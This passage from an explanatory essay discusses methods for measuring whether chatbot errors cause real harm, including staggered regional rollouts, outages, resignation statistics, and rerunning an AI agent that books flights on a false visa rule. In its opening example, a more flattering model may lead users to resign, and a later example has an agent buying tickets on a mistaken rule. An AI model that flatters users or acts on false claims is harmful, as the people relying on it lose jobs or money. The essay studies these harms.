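A chatbot update could provide a similar comparison. Suppose a company releases a more flattering model in half of its regions a week before the rest. If more people in the first half resign that month, and the two halves previously had similar resignation rates, the update is a plausible cause. The company would have to choose the regions for reasons unrelated to jobs. The researcher would also need to count resignations from a source other than the chats, such as payroll records, because users may tell a friendlier chatbot more.

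An outage removes correct answers along with false ones, so it would show the effect of the whole chatbot and not of its mistakes. It also works only as a test of quick decisions. Someone may book a flight during a six-hour outage after checking the visa rules elsewhere, but a person who has been thinking of resigning for months will wait and ask the chatbot the next day.

These comparisons need only totals, so they intrude little on users' privacy, but they can miss small effects. In a workforce of 160 million, roughly the size of the American one, a quits rate of 2.1 per cent means about 3.4 million resignations a month. The 5,000 extra resignations in the example would raise the rate by 0.003 percentage points, too little to notice in a figure with one decimal place. A researcher would need the resignation rate among the chatbot's users, preferably those who had asked about their jobs.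 Even with a clear result for the group, the researcher couldn't tell whether any particular user would otherwise have stayed.

### When the chatbot makes the booking

The record is more complete when an AI *agent*, a system that can operate websites and other software for its user, makes the booking itself. One log can then document the false statement about the visa, the search for flights, the payment and the airline's confirmation number, all with exact times.

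But it is less clear whose action the purchase was. If the agent tells the traveller that she doesn't need a visa and she then approves the purchase, she has relied on a false claim in the ordinary way. If she had asked it in advance to find and book any two-week holiday under a certain price, she may never have read anything about visas. She loses the same fare in both cases, but in the second the agent acted on the mistake, and she trusted the agent in general without holding a false belief about the rules.

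If a traveller had delegated the whole booking to a chatbot, a search for users who believed something false would miss her. So would a search for "I booked the flight", since she might write "you booked the wrong thing". Sharma and colleagues' definition of disempowerment can include such cases, because a footnote extends a user's actions to those "taken on their behalf". Researchers should still count them separately from cases of reliance, because the remedy differs. A warning that the chatbot can make mistakes may help a traveller who reads the answer before approving a purchase, but not one who sees only the confirmation.

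Agents also make part of the counterfactual easier to study. Engineers can restart a saved copy of an agent from the same point and change only the visa rule it was given, which is impossible with a human traveller. Suppose the agent buys a ticket without arranging a visa in 90 of 100 runs with the false rule and in 9 of 100 with the correct one. The relative risk is 10, so the false rule's probability of necessity for the agent's mistake is at least 90 per cent.

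The rerun has to use the same model and a copy of the websites as they were at the time, because prices and available seats change within hours. It also can't reproduce the traveller's decisions. If the correct rule had led the agent to ask her for a passport scan and a visa fee, she might have paid, chosen another country or given up on the trip, and nobody can tell from the log which she would have done.
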